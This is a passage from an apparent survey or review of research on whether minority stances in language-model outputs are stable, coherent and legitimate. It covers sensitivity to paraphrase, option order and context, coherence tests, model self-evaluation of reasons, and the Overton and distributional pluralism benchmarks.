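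Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested how much this matters for factual questions. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third was too vague to answer without clarification. They tested how well 16 measures of uncertainty identified bad answers from five models, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. When they mixed vague questions in with the single-answer ones, it scored 0.444. All 16 measures did worse in both of these settings than on single-answer questions alone.

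A question of opinion is like a question with several acceptable answers. A model will give varied answers whether it is reproducing a real division among authors or guessing. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that combining several measures doesn't solve the problem, but that adding a separate prediction of whether the question was ambiguous helped identify wrong answers.

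Consistent answers can also mislead. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that kept the same meaning across samples were wrong.

### Rewording the question

Repeating a question tests something different from changing it. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) asked models for moral judgments of stories in several languages. When an answer varied between repeats, it was only slightly more likely to also depend on how the researchers asked the question (a correlation of 0.25).

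Models were fairly stable in the largest early test of rewording, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024). The study used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, written and paraphrased by GPT-4. It compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across translations into four languages, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. The large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants, but the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

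Newer studies mostly agree that paraphrasing has little effect on capable models' answers. The study of clinical decisions rewrote the value-laden phrases in medical cases for three leading models, replacing between 20% and 100% of the words. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the usual one, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 3% for identical prompts. When the researchers reversed a phrase's meaning, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted B, the answers changed sharply. This control matters because a model that ignored the patient's wishes would also give stable answers when the phrases were paraphrased.

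Paraphrasing affected small models more than large ones. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), small models sometimes switched sides on a motion when its wording changed, while larger ones rarely did. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier work that found the same pattern, though even larger models remained vulnerable to negated or opposite statements. Reordering information can also matter more than rewording it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) set a limit on how far a model's probabilities could move before they counted as different. The probabilities stayed within that limit in at least 93.8% of cases after paraphrasing, but in as few as 70.8% after the evidence was moved to the front.

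These studies say little about minority stances, because their measures mostly follow the leading answer. Moore and colleagues used a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and P′ with their average M:

$$D_{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,M)$$

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With base-2 logarithms, a complete switch from yes to no scores 1, but a rewording that eliminates a 4% yes share scores only 0.02. Counting departures from the usual answer is even less suitable, because the lost yes answers were the departures. The rate falls from 4% to zero, so the model looks more stable than before. A study of minority stances has to compare the yes shares directly, with enough samples to measure them.

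### Option order and answer format

Changes to the layout of a question have produced much worse results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire. They measured each model's bias towards the label "A" by shuffling the answers and calculating

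$$\text{A-bias}=P(\text{“A”})-\frac{1}{k}$$

where k is the number of options. All the models had a substantial bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose "A" almost regardless of the question. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders, the answers of models trained only to predict text came out close to uniform. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question.

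Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found instability in much larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

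The options offered can also make a model appear to have a preference. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of 11 countries when they made the model favour one country in each pair. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. A model with no preference on compulsory voting could likewise answer yes because the question offers no neutral option.

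A formatting bias can look like a political position. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass Test scores +4.36 on a social scale from −10 to +10, which is clearly authoritarian. To correct for this, they averaged over four arrangements of the options and their labels, which brings such a model back to zero. They sampled 300 combinations of wording, order, language and other features for each model and condition. They also measured the share of answers that pointed in the libertarian-left direction, which is exactly 50% for a model that ignores the statements. The share was 50% for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, and about 70% for the 27B version. The larger model therefore shows a clear libertarian-left lean, although wording and language still moved its position.

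### Language and context

Translating a question can change the answer, but the change is not always noise. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that in disputes between countries, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used. Authors who write in different languages often disagree about such disputes, so a model that reproduces their views should change its answer too. Other stances were stable, and no prompting method changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar.

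The task around a question can matter more than its wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. The models chose for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. The task significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons between two contexts, both overall and on Llama 3.3 70B. On that model, paraphrasing had a significant effect in 10% of comparisons (3 of 30) and temperature in 5% (8 of 150). Chance alone produces 5% at the usual significance threshold, so temperature had no visible effect and paraphrasing may have had none either.

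The shifts were systematic, with all five models moving towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and towards those of the Global North when the prompt gave no context. Leaving out context therefore also affects the answers, and few people use a model without giving any.

A second experiment, on 50 outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money, found a stance that appeared only in some contexts. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

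### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked. The census questions concern things like a person's sex, health insurance and recent childbirth. A language model has none of these, so an even spread of answers is reasonable. Moore and colleagues asked about policies and morals, and the training text contains plenty of argument about both. This can't be the full explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found unusually even answers on opinion surveys.

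The temperature matters as well. If p_s is the probability of a yes under version s of the question, and p̄ is its average over all versions, then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\mathbb{E}_s[p_s(1-p_s)]+\mathrm{Var}_s(p_s)$$

The first term on the right is variation between repeats of the same prompt, and the second is variation between prompts. Debevc and colleagues split the variance of their political scores in the same way. Greedy decoding makes every p_s either 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and all the uncertainty appears as sensitivity to the prompt. If the probability of "yes" is 52% under one wording and 48% under another, it has barely changed, but the greedy answer flips. Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for most of their tests, while Moore and colleagues compared probabilities on the multiple-choice questions, which may explain some of the difference between their conclusions.

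The studies also judge stability by different standards. Moore and colleagues compared models with people, who are not very consistent themselves. Khan and colleagues compared shifts in models' answers with the differences between countries, which are so small that even a modest shift exceeds them. The same data can also look stable or unstable depending on the level of detail. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers to the original and paraphrased statements of the Political Compass Test correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, but a single model's position could still move substantially. Trhlik and colleagues found that models' rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, although 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The evidence for stability is weakest at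 the finer level of detail, which includes rare stances.

### The hard cases

An average of 4% yes answers can hide an effect of option order. In 1,000 samples, half in each order, the model gives 40 yes answers when "yes" comes first and none when it comes second. If order made no difference, the chance of all 40 falling in the half with "yes" first would be about one in a trillion. Paraphrasing the question without changing the option order would probably not expose the bias.

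Swapping the order does not detect a model's tendency to agree. To test for this, the researcher can reverse the question and ask whether people should be free not to vote, so that a supporter of compulsory voting has to say no. The table shows the idealised share of answers that favour compulsory voting for each of four causes. The last two columns are averages over both orders.

| Cause | That answer listed first | Listed second | Question reversed | School essay |
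|---|---|---|---|---|
| View present in every context | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Bias towards the first option | 8% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Bias towards the word "yes" | 4% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| View present only in school essays | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Real results will be less clear, partly because models handle negation badly. A model that supports a claim but misses the negation in the reversed question will answer yes to both versions, just as a model that answers yes to everything would.

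Stability across repeated samples cannot show whether a fluent argument for compulsory voting reflects a minority viewpoint or merely follows from a stray "compulsory" at the start, because a word with a fixed probability produces a steady share of such arguments. A better check is to ask the model for its reasons before its verdict, so that it doesn't commit to a side in its opening words. If the defences of compulsory voting then disappear, they probably depended on the opening word.

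The text that defends compulsory voting and then rejects it may recur just as reliably. A nonsense option will not expose it either, because a classifier that reads only the first sentence counts the text as a yes. The ungrammatical answer about the uncle may express a stable stance, but the count will miss it if the researcher discards every text in unusual English as broken.

The last row of the table describes a learned view that fails the test because it appears in only one context. The solution is to run the test within that context, with repeated samples, paraphrases and both option orders for the school essay alone. However, a researcher who tries enough contexts will eventually find one that brings out almost any stance. Choosing the contexts in advance and keeping the nonsense option in each one helps. If the school essay also makes the model defend compulsory voting for people born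 on a Tuesday, it has probably just made the model more willing to argue for anything.

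## Coherence: reasons and answers to related questions

A stance can turn up in every batch of samples and still have no connection to anything else the model writes. Tests of coherence look for such connections, which can hold at three levels:

- Within a text, the sentences should stay on topic and not contradict one another.
- Between a stance and its reasons, the reasons should support the stance. "Voting should be compulsory, because 95% of people already vote" contains no contradiction, but high turnout makes compulsion less necessary.
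- Across questions, the answers should fit together. Someone who supports compulsory voting because citizens owe their community some of their time would normally support jury service too.

A text can pass at one level and fail at another. The ungrammatical answer about the uncle gives a good reason, while a fluent essay may conflict with the model's answers to related questions. An answer to one question bears on another only if the reason given for it applies to both. Someone who supports compulsory voting because it takes only ten minutes can consistently oppose compulsory national service.

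### Correlations across a survey

A model can match the share of people who support each of two policies and still miss that supporters of one usually oppose the other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, by Williams, Weeber and colleagues, tests for this failure using 193 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of social, political and religious values.

They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, in two ways. One was a persona prompt that told the small model Phi-3 to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of Phi-3 with extra training on Reddit posts from each group. Every simulated group answered every question 500 times at a temperature of 0.9. The analysis had four steps:

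1. Calculate each group's mean answer to each question on a scale from 0 to 1. This leaves out 18 questions whose options have no order, so 175 remain.
2. For every pair of questions, correlate the ten group means. If the groups that value family more also respect authority more, the pair gets a positive correlation.
3. Do the same for the human respondents.
4. Compare the model's correlations with the human ones.

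If A_{q,s} is the mean answer of group s to question q, then

$$C_{ij}=\mathrm{corr}(A_{i,\cdot},A_{j,\cdot}),\qquad \rho=\mathrm{corr}(u^{\text{human}},u^{\text{model}})$$

where u lists the correlations C_ij for all pairs of questions. A ρ of 1 means that the model reproduces the human pattern, and the root mean square error (RMSE) also takes into account whether the correlations have the right size.

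To interpret the scores, the researchers estimated a floor and a ceiling. For the floor, they shuffled each question's ten human means among the groups, which keeps the values but destroys the links between questions. For the ceiling, they randomly split each group's human respondents into halves and compared the halves.

| | ρ, questions | RMSE, questions | ρ, topics | RMSE, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
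| Floor (shuffled) | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Ceiling (split half) | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Both methods recovered only a little of the human structure. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT's pattern no longer resembled the human one. OpinionGPT had matched human answers to individual questions more closely than persona prompts had, so a close match on individual questions is not evidence that the answers fit together. Williams and colleagues suggest that separate training may have let the group versions diverge, whereas the persona prompts all ran on one model.

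They also raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, which increased the variance of the answers from 0.104 to 0.112 for OpinionGPT and from 0.068 to 0.078 for persona prompts. The answers to single questions moved closer to the human ones, and fewer questions got the same answer in every sample. But invalid answers, which match none of the options, became much more common, especially for OpinionGPT, so they used 0.9 as a compromise. They compared answers to single questions and not correlations, so the extra variance could have been either organised disagreement or scatter.

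Phi-3 is a weak model by current standards. Reversing the order of the options moved its mean answers by about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the researchers reversed the order in half of the samples to compensate. A model's values may also be structured differently from people's. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in language models, social responsibility, rule-following and rationality go together, and that all three conflict with risk-taking. Values measured with two very different sets of prompts correlated at 0.87 on average within a model. A poor match with people therefore does not prove that a model's answers are unconnected to one another.

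### From group means to single samples

Each prompt in the survey study contained only one question, so there are no pairs of answers from the same sample. The study's correlations are between group means and may not hold among individuals. Suppose 4% of one group favour compulsory voting and 4% favour compulsory national service, and both figures are 8% in another group. Support for the two policies rises together across the groups, even if nobody favours both. There were also only ten groups, some of which overlap (an American woman belongs to at least two), so a few unusual groups can shape most of the correlations.

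Williams and colleagues describe a version that would work within samples. The model would answer each question with its earlier answers still in the prompt, so that each run produced a complete questionnaire, and the researcher would correlate answers across runs. Studying minority stances this way would take many runs. If the model answers yes to compulsory voting in 4% of runs, 500 runs yield 20 such questionnaires, and a percentage based on 20 has a standard error of up to 11 points. Reducing that to 5 points takes 2,500 runs. The order of the questions would have to vary, since early answers influence later ones. The researcher would also need a rule for incomplete questionnaires. With persona prompts, between 5% and 6% of answers were invalid. If 5% of answers are invalid and the failures are independent, about one run in 20,000 would have valid answers to all 193 questions.

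*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) came close to this design by putting all 57 items of a questionnaire into one prompt. The items measure 19 values that psychologists arrange in a circle. In people, neighbouring values such as independence and novelty go together, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and conformity, conflict. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, running each kind of prompt 300 times at each of two temperatures.

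With a plain prompt, the models tended either to give nearly identical answers in every run or to answer inconsistently about the same value. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws", the values formed a circle like the one found in people. The mismatch with the human arrangement, where 0 is a perfect fit, was between 0.42 and 0.92 for the plain prompt and between 0.10 and 0.23 for the prompt with a value. In most of the models, naming one value also raised the scores of its neighbours and lowered those on the far side of the circle. So models can produce coherent sets of answers, but they were least coherent with the plain prompt, which matters most for finding minority stances.

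Simulated people can also be too coherent, so answers that fit together may reflect a stereotype. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models complete a 44-item personality test as each of 1,144 invented people with 26 attributes each. They estimated the number of independent directions in which answers varied around each person. The estimate was 14.4 for human participants and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the models. The eighth model scored 22.3, but its simulated people came near only 6% of the human participants. The models that expressed the assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them far beyond any normal difference between groups of people.

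### Reasons and second thoughts

People who label data for machine learning also give rare answers, some by mistake and others because they disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite a finding that pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets of human preferences.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, used annotators' reasons to separate real disagreement from error. The task was natural language inference, in which someone reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence is true, false or neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, giving each pair one or more labels and writing a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an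 error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason.

In one pair, the premise was that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second sentence was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "true" and gave a reason that only repeated the $5 price. Another chose "false" because the price in the premise was 5 or 6 cents. Two chose "neither" because the premise includes only the lowest price. On review, the annotators who chose "true" and "false" rejected their own reasons, while both who chose "neither" stood by theirs.

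Of 878 different labels, 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per pair only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. Colleagues were generally stricter than authors, and their majority verdict would have removed 236 labels. But two of three colleagues accepted the reason for "false" that its own author had rejected.

Rarity was a poor guide to error. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of the same pairs. Of the 100 labels that the fewest crowdworkers had chosen, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random sample of 100. For each of the other 65, at least one person who had assigned the label stood by it.

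The method has its own bias, because annotators judged their reasons alongside everyone else's and some may have dropped a defensible label because their colleagues had all chosen another. Xu and colleagues conclude that reasons help interpret disagreement but do not fully show which cases are errors.

### When a model judges its own reasons

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) repeated the procedure with four Llama and Qwen models in place of people. Each model wrote reasons for every label it could justify and then scored its own reasons from 0 to 1.

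The models gave reasons for almost every label, even though the prompt allowed them to skip one. They averaged between 2.87 and 3 of the three labels per pair, while the four human annotators together had used 1.76. All four models also scored their reasons lower when they saw them all together than when they scored them one at a time. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

The models' scores matched the human verdicts only weakly. The researchers ranked the human labels by these scores and measured average precision, which is high when the errors are near the top of the list. A random order scores 14.7%. The four models scored between 13.6% and 26.8%, depending on the model and how many reasons it was given at once. In the original study, GPT-4 reached 31.3% by judging the reasons people had written, and the annotators' colleagues reached 46.5%. Still, the models' judgments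 contained some information. When Zuo and colleagues removed the labels that the models had rejected, small classifiers trained on the remaining data improved on one of two measures. Removing the labels that people had withdrawn made the classifiers worse on both.

If a model rates its own defence of compulsory voting as good, this mainly shows that it can recognise an argument for that position. The human version works because the same person chooses and reviews the label. A model that reviews a rare answer in a new conversation will usually start from its majority view, and it may reject a sound argument for a yes because its usual answer is no. The researcher should therefore ask only whether the reason supports the answer, not whether the answer is right. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could marginalise minority perspectives, and they suggest keeping low-scoring answers for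 further review.

The model's approval is stronger evidence that an answer is coherent if the model rarely approves bad reasons. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 40 of the 60 yes answers were coherent and 20 were broken. If the model approves 90% of the coherent ones and 30% of the broken ones, 36 of the 42 approved answers are coherent, or 86%. If it approves 95% and 85%, the share is 69%, barely above the 67% before any test. One way to measure the approval rate for broken answers is to pair answers with reasons for the opposite stance, such as a yes with a defence of free choice, and count how many the model approves.

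### Missing knowledge or real variety

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model may give different answers because it doesn't know the right one (epistemic uncertainty) or because several are valid (aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the subject itself).

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a Swedish lake to illustrate two sources of uncertainty. If a model is uncertain how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", it lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is correct, but it can be uncertain how to continue "Vänern is" simply because many continuations are correct.

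Their test relies on copying. The researcher takes a prompt p and the model's k most probable next tokens. For each token t, the model receives p followed by t, then a marker that separates documents, then p again. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should treat the first document as a source and copy t. If it knows that many continuations are possible, one example should hardly affect it. The score is the lowest entropy that any of the inserted tokens produces:

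$$U(p)=\min_{i\le k}\,H\big(P(\cdot\mid p\,t_i\,\Vert\,p)\big)$$

Here H is entropy and ∥ is the separator. A low score means at least one inserted token made the model much more certain, which suggests missing knowledge.

The idea worked in a toy experiment. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a randomly chosen answer that stayed fixed, so the model could memorise it. For the others, the answer was redrawn at random each time. When the model had not memorised a fixed answer, it copied whichever answer the researchers inserted, right or wrong. It ignored inserted answers to questions whose answers were redrawn.

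The results on real text were modest. The researchers took words LLaMA 7B was uncertain about and assumed that it lacked knowledge if a much larger model was confident. Between 68% and 71% of the time, the test ranked such a word above one that both models were uncertain about (chance is 50%). The figure dropped to 56% without the separator, and the test failed with another family of models, Pythia. A probe trained on the small model's internal numbers did much better, at over 90% for LLaMA, but training it required the larger model.

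To test a stance, the researcher would insert a document that answers yes to compulsory voting and ask the question again after the separator. If the model's usual 4% of yes answers reflects a known division among authors, one more author who says yes should leave the share near 4%. A jump to 40% would suggest that the model has little information about how opinion divides. Iterative prompting extends this test by adding answers over several rounds and tracking how the share changes. On questions of opinion, neither version can be checked against a correct answer, and the experiments above tested single tokens, so they provide little evidence about whole stances.

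The separator also matters because, under the mixture hypothesis, rare answers are linked within one document but not across documents. A learned view should therefore stay the same in the copying test but carry over to the other answers in a test of related answers.

A sampling accident fits neither kind of uncertainty. A model can sample "compulsory" by chance even though it knows the subject and no author would have chosen that word there. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also calls the division into two kinds too crude for language models.

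Later methods also use other models' answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to one another with how similar they are to other models' answers. A large gap suggests that the model lacks knowledge. If several independently trained models answer yes about 4% of the time, that answer is unlikely to be peculiar to one model, though models trained on similar text can share a mistake. The method also fails if the other models are near copies of the first.

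*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures how many ways a question can be understood instead of how much the answers vary. Different readings can lead to the same answer, which hides the variation in readings. Goloburda and colleagues found that models often settle on one reading of a vague question and answer it with apparent confidence, so repeated sampling may not reveal the ambiguity.

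### Weighing related answers

Bayes' rule turns a set of related answers into a single figure. The odds that a yes reflects a learned view, after answers a₁ to a_n, are

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(a_i\mid\text{learned view})}{P(a_i\mid\text{noise})}$$

In the example of 1,000 answers, coherent yes answers outnumber broken ones by 2 to 1. Suppose, generously, that every coherent yes reflects a learned view. The researcher now asks five related questions in the same conversation, for instance about jury service and fines for not voting. Each answer agrees with the yes with probability 0.8 under a learned view and 0.5 under noise. If all five agree, the odds become

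$$2\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{5}\approx 21$$

or about 21 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. An answer that disagrees multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With four agreeing answers out of five the odds are therefore about 5 to 1, and with three they are 1.3 to 1, lower than before the test.

The calculation treats the five answers as independent evidence. If the questions are five wordings of one question, the answers count as one, and the odds rise only to 3.2 to 1. A question on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether polling stations should have ramps, adds nothing because both probabilities are close to 1. The consistent answer to some of the questions should be "no", or a model that outputs "yes" every time will pass.

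Only the first answer needs permissive sampling, since the minority stance might not appear without it. To avoid adding more noise to the evidence, the researcher can ask the later questions at an ordinary temperature or read the answers' probabilities directly.

The 0.5 is the least justified number in the example. It assumes that after a noisy yes, the model's answer to each related question is equally likely to agree or disagree with that yes. But the model might return to its majority view, in which case agreement would be rare and five agreeing answers would be very strong evidence of a minority viewpoint. Its later answers might also tend to stay consistent with the noisy yes, in which case five agreeing answers would be weak evidence.

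### Consistency with whatever came before

A language model tends to stay consistent with the text so far, however that text was produced. The toy model copied wrong answers as readily as right ones. When Rozen and colleagues gave models a single value, the models expressed a whole set of values that matched it. So if a model says yes and then gives five answers that agree, the agreement may show only that the yes was already in the text.

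Inserting the same "yes" by hand does not work as a control, because the model assigns the same probabilities to everything that follows whether a researcher or the sampler produced the word. Related answers can therefore help only where the noise has left a trace in the text, as it has in the broken answers.

A better control is to replace the model's first answer with an arbitrary stance that probably no author has ever held, such as "Voting should be compulsory only for people born on a Tuesday". The researcher could then ask five questions on which a supporter of that rule might be expected to take a particular side, such as whether people born on a Tuesday should also do more jury service. None of the expected answers should follow logically from the stance. If one did, a model that can reason would give it regardless of what it had learned about people's opinions. The inserted answer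 should match the real one in length and style.

The rate of agreement after the arbitrary stance shows how readily the model builds a consistent character around anything at all. It can replace the assumed 0.5 in the calculation:

| Agreement after an arbitrary stance | Odds after five agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 21 to 1 |
| 60% | 8.4 to 1 |
| 70% | 3.9 to 1 |
| 80% | 2 to 1 |

In the last row, the related answers are worthless because the model agrees with an invented position as often as with a real one. A single invented position could be unusually easy or hard to elaborate, so the researcher should average over several.

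Another approach is to delete every sentence that states a position on compulsory voting, keep the reasons, and ask the model in a new conversation which side they support. The model then has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. "An obligation to vote leads people to inform themselves" clearly supports compulsory voting, while "The ballot is older than its own Tuesday" supports neither side.

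## Which minority views count as legitimate

A text can pass every test of coherence and still defend a position that nobody holds, such as compulsory voting for people born on a Tuesday. Whether a filter should keep such a text depends on what makes a view legitimate. The word covers at least five properties, and a stance can have one and lack another:

- Coherent: the parts of the view fit together. The Tuesday rule is coherent, but probably nobody holds it.
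- Held by real people: some voters want lower taxes, more spending on everything and no borrowing, which is not coherent.
- Reasonable: some evidence or wide support speaks for the view. In 1970 it was reasonable to think that stress caused most stomach ulcers, but it was false.
- True: the number of stars in the galaxy is either even or odd, so one of those two claims is true, but nobody has grounds for asserting either.
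- Harmless: the belief that the Earth is flat hurts almost nobody, and it is false.

Truth is little help with a question like compulsory voting, since people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the policy.

Several later benchmarks take their definition of "reasonable" from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024). An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Further restrictions, such as safety, may apply, in which case a reasonable answer must also be harmless. Under this definition, a false belief can qualify just because a third of the population shares it, but a view held by 1% of people can qualify only through evidence.

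Some factual questions also have more than one legitimate answer, because the right answer depends on whose authority a reader recognises. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 such disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes.

### A stance that 1% of people hold

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism that a model could have. Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer from a requested perspective. Overton and distributional pluralism both concern the range of answers a model gives, but they treat rare views differently.

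*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. Here the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to a question x. A response meets the standard if it presents every answer in the window, and several responses can also meet it jointly.

*Distributional pluralism* requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If G is the population and y an answer,

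$$P_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)\approx P_G(y\mid x)$$

Suppose 1% of a population would replace elections with a lottery. Under Overton pluralism, every full answer about how to choose a parliament must mention this idea if it is inside the Overton window, and none should if it is outside. Distributional pluralism requires about one answer in a hundred to propose a lottery, and the rest can omit it. Even a model that matched the population perfectly would produce no lottery proposal in 37% of batches of 100 samples, and those batches would fail the Overton standard.

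Leaving out the lottery also affects different measures by different amounts. If the window contains five views, omitting one lowers the share covered from 100% to 80%. Total variation distance, a common measure of distributional mismatch, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Moving the lottery's 1% to another answer produces a distance of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a starker example. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. They recommend checking for missing answers separately.

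Overton and distributional pluralism both have weaknesses that matter for rare views. Overton pluralism can create false balance, because the lottery may get as much space as a view that half the population shares. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models were poor at this in 2024. Distributional pluralism needs a population to match, and a general chatbot has no obvious one. A 4% share of answers in favour of compulsory voting could be about right for one country and far too low for another. Matching the whole population can also hide errors about groups within it. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an answer 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

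### Collecting the views people hold

Testing a model for Overton or distributional pluralism requires a human reference set, a record of the positions people take on a question. Researchers have built such sets by asking people directly, mining their discussions and mapping their texts.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people directly. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, 15 on political issues such as gun control and 45 on values and everyday life. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, and each person did the following for three of the questions:

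1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 to 5.
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. If W(x) is the set of viewpoints found for question x, the model's coverage is

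$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of viewpoints in }W(x)\text{ that the answer covers}}{|W(x)|}$$

The eight models averaged 0.39 after adjustment for question difficulty. The figure was only 0.69 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight had covered it. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the size of its group. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%) would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them.

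A low score does not always mean the answer omits a view. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints, not even the one that 61% of participants shared. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that people with the same view can disagree about whether an answer represents it, which may keep a large group's average below 4.

Rare views raise the opposite problem. About 60 people answered each question, so a view that 1% of the public holds had a 55% chance of being absent. Some groups consisted of one person, who may hold a rare view or may have voted carelessly, so it is also hard to tell a minority view from noise in the human data. When the researchers checked their groups, they found that people approved 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it. But a person alone in a group has nobody to agree with, so the check provides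 no evidence about the rarest views.

To avoid repeating the survey for every new model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. It ranked the eight models much as people had, with a correlation of 0.88. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other answers. It is therefore more useful for comparing models than for finding out whether people with a rare view feel represented.

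The second kind of reference set uses opinions that people volunteered. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 threads from Reddit forums about economics, politics and personal disputes. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, clusters the opinions and summarises each cluster. A language model then judges whether an answer expresses each summary. Answers covered fewer of the summarised opinions when the user revealed a belief of their own, because the models then left out opposing views.

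This design can pick up opinions that survey writers would not have thought of, but only from people who post on Reddit. The matching is also lenient. The judge agreed with human raters 80% of the time on 100 pairs of answers and opinions, and Mundada and colleagues found that most of its errors were false matches between subtly different opinions on the same topic. They argue that this affects all models equally, so comparisons between them still hold. It would still be a serious flaw for anyone using a match to decide whether one rare text expresses a real view.

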